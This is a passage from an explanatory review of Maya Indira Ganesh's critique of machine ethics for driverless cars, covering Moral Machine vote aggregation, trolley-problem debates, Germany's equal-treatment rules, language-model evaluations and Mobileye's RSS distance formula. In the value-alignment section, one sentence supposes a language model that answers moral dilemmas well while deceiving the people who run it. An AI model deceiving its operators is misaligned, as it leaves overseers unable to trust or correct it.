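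The second step allows for people being inconsistent. If two outcomes have equal scores for a person, the model gives each a 50% chance of being that person's choice. If one leads by 1.2 points, its chance rises to about 88%, based on the normal distribution. The software searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

Suppose a car can spare either two adults or one child, and there are three voters. This example uses invented weights and leaves out the other features.

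| | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for sparing two adults | Score for sparing one child | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Two adults |
| Voter 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Two adults |
| Voter 3 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | One child |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | One child |

The car would spare the child, although two of the three voters would rather spare the adults. Averaging lets one voter with a very strong preference outweigh two with milder ones.

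Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights in advance because a car could not run millions of individual models in a split second. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten, so conflicts like the one in the table were rare. They also proved that the outcome with the highest score under the averaged weights wins under most common voting rules, so designers don't have to settle which voting rule is best.

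The 98.2% measures only how well the shortcut agrees with the models of the voters, not whether those models are accurate or the winner is morally right. Each player had answered only about 14 questions, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In the team's simulation, which had only ten features, 30 answers per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time. A later paper, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), adds that such a system needs protection against people who lie about their preferences or vote more than once.

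Ganesh's argument depends on this move from rules to statistics. A top-down designer writes a rule such as "spare the larger group", which other people can read and dispute. In the example above, the conclusion that the child should live came from an average rather than from a rule that someone wrote.

Ganesh draws a real contrast but overstates it. A list of 23 average weights is also a kind of rule, and it would fit on a page. People chose the features, gave every voter an equal say, and decided that the vote should apply only when technical and legal solutions have failed. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that features such as gender and profession are contentious. They proposed voting because nobody had agreed on a ground truth, and they offered society's opinion as a substitute. Ganesh misdescribes this as wanting to crowdsource a "ground truth" for ethics.

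### Do real cars face trolley problems?

Ganesh takes her main criticism of the trolley problem from Heather Roff, who argued in 2018 that driverless cars do not make decisions this way. A car's software makes a long series of small decisions, each based on the probabilities of what will happen next. The Arizona crash fits this description, since Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg and never weighed her life against somebody else's.

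Ganesh mentions the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids only in passing, although their 2016 article directly addresses how trolley cases differ from real crashes. In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot, while companies and regulators plan a car's behaviour together, long in advance. Trolley cases also set aside legal responsibility and treat outcomes as certain, neither of which is possible on a real road.

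Awad and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter how rare the dilemmas are, because people need to agree beforehand on how to resolve them. In a 2019 article that Ganesh quotes, Jean-François Bonnefon and other members of the team grant that trolley dilemmas lack realism but call them the "unrealistic discrete version of a very real dilemma that emerges at a statistical level". If a car keeps a little further from trucks, for example, it may pass a little closer to cyclists. The extra risk on one trip is tiny, but over millions of trips it affects who gets hurt.

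This is a good reason to study how cars distribute risk, which the Moral Machine did not do. In its scenarios, each character was certain to live or die, and the car always correctly identified who was a child and who was a criminal. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

Ganesh reads "statistical" as a reference to datasets and machine learning, and takes the passage as a sign that the team wanted to model the world through data. But Bonnefon and his colleagues seem to mean the pattern of injuries that builds up over many journeys. That pattern would exist even if engineers wrote every line of the car's software by hand. Noothigattu and colleagues' system is much better evidence for her argument than this passage.

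### Equal treatment

Millar told Ganesh that the Moral Machine was "more behavioural economics than ethics" and had ignored existing work by ethicists. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that players had no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and randomly gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Of those who had the third option, 97.9% took it. About 80% chose equal treatment when the groups were children and elderly people. The number of lives was the only factor on which most people still wanted the car to favour one group.

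Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality look more attractive than it was, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study with more neutral wording, in which the share choosing equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender.

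The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from a page where players could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the team found the same preferences as in the game for humans, more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians. The most common position for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment. The game had found a preference for people of higher status, and the team accepted that this discrepancy was real.

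The sliders are weaker evidence than they look, because each one started near an estimate based on the player's earlier answers rather than in the middle. That could easily have pulled players towards the choices the game had just forced on them. The two sides broadly agree about numbers of lives, gender and status but disagree about age, where the answer seems to depend on how researchers ask. Ganesh leaves out most of this, citing Bigman and Gray in her chapter only for the point that the players were not representative.

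Germany had already chosen equal treatment on principle. In June 2017, its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published a report with 20 rules. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Commission member Christoph Lütge gives human dignity as the reason in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, the Technical University of Munich. The same rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and another puts human life above animal life.

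Awad and colleagues accept that governments need not follow public opinion, but they predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Even if they are right, a backlash would not show that the rule is wrong, because the commission appeals to human dignity, not to what most people prefer. The rule would also be easy to add to the voting system. In the example above, it would give an adult and a child equal weight, and the car would spare the two adults.

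### The Moral Machine as a test for language models

Researchers have since used the players' answers to evaluate AI. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave 75 versions of language models between 5,000 and 10,000 text dilemmas each and measured how far their preferences were from the human averages on all nine factors. On average, a model ten times as large was only about 21% closer, and size explained about half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

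Takemoto calls this closeness "alignment with human preferences", but the averages come from a game in which players could not ask for equal treatment. A model that followed the German rule would ignore age, and that alone would put it at least 0.49 away from the human result.

A language model's preferences can also match people's in direction but differ in strength. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that versions of GPT-4 scored above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, while people scored about 0.6. A car that relied on such a model would almost always follow preferences that many players were willing to override.

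## The argument that computing ethics changes what ethics means

Even if the Moral Machine's players had given excellent answers, Ganesh would object to the project. Her main argument, in the abstract and final chapter of the thesis, is that building ethics into software changes what people mean by ethics. It has four steps:

1. Designers turn ethics into a calculation. Moral reasoning is something people do, alone or together and often with discomfort. In machine ethics it becomes the output of rules or statistics.
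2. The calculation needs a world that software can read. A car cannot weigh a pedestrian's life until computer vision has classified her, so its makers turn streets and people into maps, labels and probabilities.
3. People, roads and rules change to suit the software. Drivers submit to cameras that check their attention, and governments refit motorways.
4. Regulators still look for a human decision to judge. They hold a driver responsible for a crash, although much of what led to it happened in software they cannot follow.

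Ganesh calls the result "computational governance", in which software orders people and places in terms it can process. Designers who set out to regulate the car end up regulating everyone near it as well. She draws on the Belgian legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, whose term "algorithmic governmentality" means using computed predictions about people to steer what they do.

Ganesh argues that a calculation shouldn't count as ethics, because she reads Philippa Foot's trolley essay as showing that the arguing is itself the ethics. She imagines someone who would sacrifice a pregnant woman to save a scientist who has just discovered a vaccine. That person might be ashamed to say so in company, but software could make the same choice without shame. She compares this to armed drones, using Grégoire Chamayou's word "necroethics", a doctrine of killing well. Once people accept that a weapon is precise,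 they argue about its error rate and forget to ask whether to kill. This is a real danger, but calculation doesn't have to remove the discomfort. Somebody still has to choose the weights the software uses, and Germany's ethics commission considered the same dilemmas and told carmakers not to rank people by age or gender.

Ganesh gives a good historical example to support the claim that streets and habits change. Early American pedestrians were used to horse-drawn carriages and misjudged the speed of cars. The car industry pushed to make jaywalking an offence, which moved the blame onto pedestrians. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng similarly said that pedestrians should be "lawful and considerate" around driverless cars. But jaywalking laws came about without computers or computed ethics, and engineers would have to make streets readable even for a driverless car with no moral software.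 The example supports a claim about cars in general much better than one about ethics.

In another of her examples, unrelated to driving, Facebook's partly automated moderation treated Nick Ut's photograph of Kim Phuc, a girl burned by napalm in Vietnam, as child nudity. The outcome depended on how the system classified the picture, not on what it showed. Facebook restored the photograph after a public outcry, but there may be no chance to reverse the error when a car misclassifies a pedestrian.

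### Fair algorithms, partial ethics and refusal

Ganesh uses research on fairness in algorithms to develop her distinction between "the ethics of x" and "ethical x", where x is a technology. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial recognition software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ did worse on darker-skinned and female faces, because the training images showed mostly lighter-skinned and male ones. An engineer who wants an ethical algorithm can add images until the error rates match. Someone concerned with the ethics of the algorithm would also ask who will use it. If the police use it, a more accurate system could make life worse for people they already watch closely.

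The thesis ends with two alternatives to machine ethics, one of which is a partial ethics, an idea Ganesh takes from the geographer Louise Amoore. Software has only a partial view of the world, which depends on its training data and design, so people should consider those limits when they decide how much authority to give it. The thesis is vague about what this would mean for a car, but the Arizona crash suggests one use. Uber's engineers could have made the car slow down whenever the software reclassified Elaine Herzberg.

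The ethics of refusal comes from Ramon Amaro, a philosopher of technology at University College London, who asks for a "right of refusal to representation". He does not accept that Black people's lives will improve once software recognises them correctly. Ganesh says that refusal does not mean going off the grid. For cars, it means starting the discussion from how people need to travel, how much energy that takes and what disabled people require, rather than from an imagined crash. People might well conclude that a city needs something other than driverless cars.

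This parallel does not hold for driverless cars. People can have good reasons to avoid facial recognition, but nobody wants a car to fail to detect them at a crossing. Ganesh half acknowledges this when she writes that going unrecognised can be as precarious as being recognised. Once the cars are on the street, refusing better detection would endanger the people whom the software already detects worst. Refusal is more convincing when the question is whether to allow the cars at all.

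### How could a neglected proposal change ethics?

Ganesh weakens her own argument by writing that the industry and others "largely ignored" the trolley problem after critics had challenged it. She notes that in 2018 the World Economic Forum publicly called it the wrong approach to regulating driverless cars. If no carmaker adopted a moral algorithm, it is hard to see how such an algorithm could have changed what ethics means.

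Her best answer uses Alfred Nordmann's idea of "speculative ethics". An ethicist imagines a future technology and works out what moral problems it would cause. People then treat the technology as inevitable and the problems as urgent, and pay less attention to what engineers are actually building. Ganesh says this happened with nanotechnology. She also cites the Asilomar principles of 1975, which left the ethical oversight of genetic engineering to geneticists. A thought experiment can therefore help an industry even if no engineer uses it, because it makes companies look responsible while outsiders debate the wrong question.

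This is plausible, but the thesis doesn't show that it happened with cars. Ganesh writes only that "perhaps" the industry was finding ways to evade regulation, and she names no rule that officials dropped or weakened because of the trolley problem. The German commission responded with a list of rules written by people, which is close to the opposite of computed ethics. Her evidence supports the smaller claim that the trolley problem took up attention that real crashes and poorly paid data workers deserved. That changed what people discussed as ethics for several years, but it is a much smaller change than software governing a city.

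Ganesh also writes that the Moral Machine "presages" a form of governance based on risk and correlation. Because this is a prediction, what carmakers had done by 2021 cannot refute it. Takemoto's later tests of language models give her some support. They show that researchers now use the players' answers, which carmakers passed over, to judge AI, although this is still far from governing people.

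### A rule that people can read

Ganesh also claims that computed ethics is legible only to machines. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a scheme for preventing common crashes that Ganesh lists under machine ethics, is a clear counterexample. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says the scheme is meant to "formalize and contextualize human judgment" about driving. Ganesh traces the rules to common crashes, but the basic rule comes from Newtonian mechanics, according to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Mobileye was already using RSS in its test fleet by 2019, so RSS, unlike the trolley problem, had reached real cars.

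Driving instructors tell learners to stay two or three seconds behind the car in front. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* replaces this advice with a minimum distance, and a car that gets closer has to brake until the gap is safe again. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) calls the braking a "proper response". The gap has to be long enough even if the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, and the rear car speeds up for a moment before it responds and then brakes only moderately. The formula is:

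d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − f² ÷ 2c

Here d is the minimum gap, v is the rear car's speed, t is its response time, a is the most it could accelerate in that time, and b is how hard it then brakes. f is the front car's speed, and c is its hardest braking. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

In this invented example, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

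| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car before it responds | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.3 m |
| Rear car while braking | 21² ÷ (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car while braking | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 10.3 + 55.1 − 25.0 | 40.4 m |

At this speed, a car covers 40 metres in about two seconds, so the formula gives roughly the same gap as the driving instructor's advice. A similar rule sets the minimum distance to the side. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) counts a situation as dangerous only if both gaps are too small, so a car in the next lane doesn't trigger the brakes.

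Anyone who remembers school physics can check this rule and argue with its settings. The settings also contain a value judgement. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars, where the safest car would crawl along in case a child ran out, blocking traffic. Society has to decide how much risk is reasonable, which *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calls a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* suggests that one country could require longer gaps and another could put more weight on smooth traffic, just as speed limits depend on local conditions. Mobileye says a Chinese industry alliance has already based a standard on RSS.

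But the formula depends on the front car's speed, which perception software has to estimate. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the software estimates 20, the car behind will calculate a safe gap of 40 metres instead of 51. In the Florida crash, Tesla's software apparently missed the truck, so it would have had no measurements of the truck to use in a formula like this.

The road surface causes a similar problem. If ice limited the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² while the front car could still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap would rise to 95.5 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that people are unlikely to want a car that assumes the worst everywhere. A person or software therefore has to judge which conditions apply. Ganesh writes that a car processes a tree or a dog as statistical relationships that only its own systems can read. She is largely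 right about perception, but wrong to extend the point to every rule that relies on perception.

RSS also bears on her claim that regulators look for a human to judge. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. After a collision, responsibility can fall on whichever party did not respond properly. In an example from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), another driver cuts in recklessly, and the car following the rules is not responsible for the crash.

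Courts don't have to accept this. If they did, a human driver could be blamed on the basis of a company's formula and evidence from that company's sensors. Elish's moral crumple zone would then include people outside the automated car. Ganesh discusses RSS only as a way of preventing crashes and overlooks its possible use in assigning blame, which may be the best support in it for her argument.

### Value alignment and *Auto-Correct*

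Ganesh treats machine ethics and "value alignment" as two names for the same thing. This partly fits how developers train language models. They often work bottom-up, asking people which of two answers is better and training the model towards the preferred one, and some also work top-down from written principles. Developers also have to decide whose values to use. In a 2020 paper that Ganesh cites, Iason Gabriel discusses looking for principles that different moral traditions share, choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society, and combining people's preferences as in a vote. But much alignment work has little to do with moral dilemmas. Developers also want a model to follow instructions, tell the truth and accept correction, and a model could give good answers to trolley problems while deceiving the people who run it.

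*What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* (ArtEZ Press), the opening chapter of Ganesh's later book, more accurately calls the two fields "related". The book, *Auto-Correct* (Ganesh, 2024), is a 224-page reworking of the thesis. The publisher dates it to 2024, although her interviewer gives 2025. Doctoral candidates in Germany have to publish their theses, and Ganesh told the Institute of Network Cultures that she used the requirement to write for the kind of people she teaches, who build technology or make decisions about it. The book's title comes from the thesis's first chapter, and the phrase "ethical apparatus" no longer appears on the cover.

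The opening chapter keeps the car's three identities and repeats the claim about computational governance almost word for word. It adds the example of Ganesh's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot cope with the layout and floors of her 1920s flat in Berlin. In the ArtEZ Press chapter, she writes that the Roomba, like the driverless car, works when the world around it changes to accommodate its limits.

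In the chapter, Ganesh also welcomes efforts to stop language models giving racist or misogynist answers, but points out that such corrections can go wrong. Google's Gemini produced pictures of a female pope and Black Nazis when its developers tried to make its images more diverse. The chapter goes further than the thesis by predicting that large-scale statistical analysis "will replace human moral conflict resolution". Yet it calls the debate about the ethics of driverless cars "short-lived", which makes that debate weak evidence for such a large prediction. The Gemini case also partly counts against the prediction, because people objected to the pictures and got Google to pause the feature.

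Dmitry Muravyov, a doctoral researcher at TU Delft who studies how algorithms fail, interviewed Ganesh for the Institute of Network Cultures in 2025. She said that failures are useful because they show how a system works outside controlled conditions, and that promises of a later "real version" let companies avoid answering for the present one. She also said that machine ethics can work on a small scale, but that it might be better to stop calling it "ethics" because people have overused the word until it is hollow. She would rather they argued openly about values and power.

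Muravyov, who teaches ethics to engineers, objected that individual decisions still carry moral weight, though he granted that unions might handle many of the engineers' problems better than ethics courses. Ganesh agreed that there is "no substitute for personal reckoning".

Ganesh described irony as a way to stay involved with technology without being fully reconciled to it. A disabled colleague had once told her that she did not want her devices to work too smoothly, because breakdowns show who is being left out. Ganesh was more cautious about refusal than in the thesis. Refusal "isn't a blueprint", she told the Institute of Network Cultures, because nobody can exist outside these systems.
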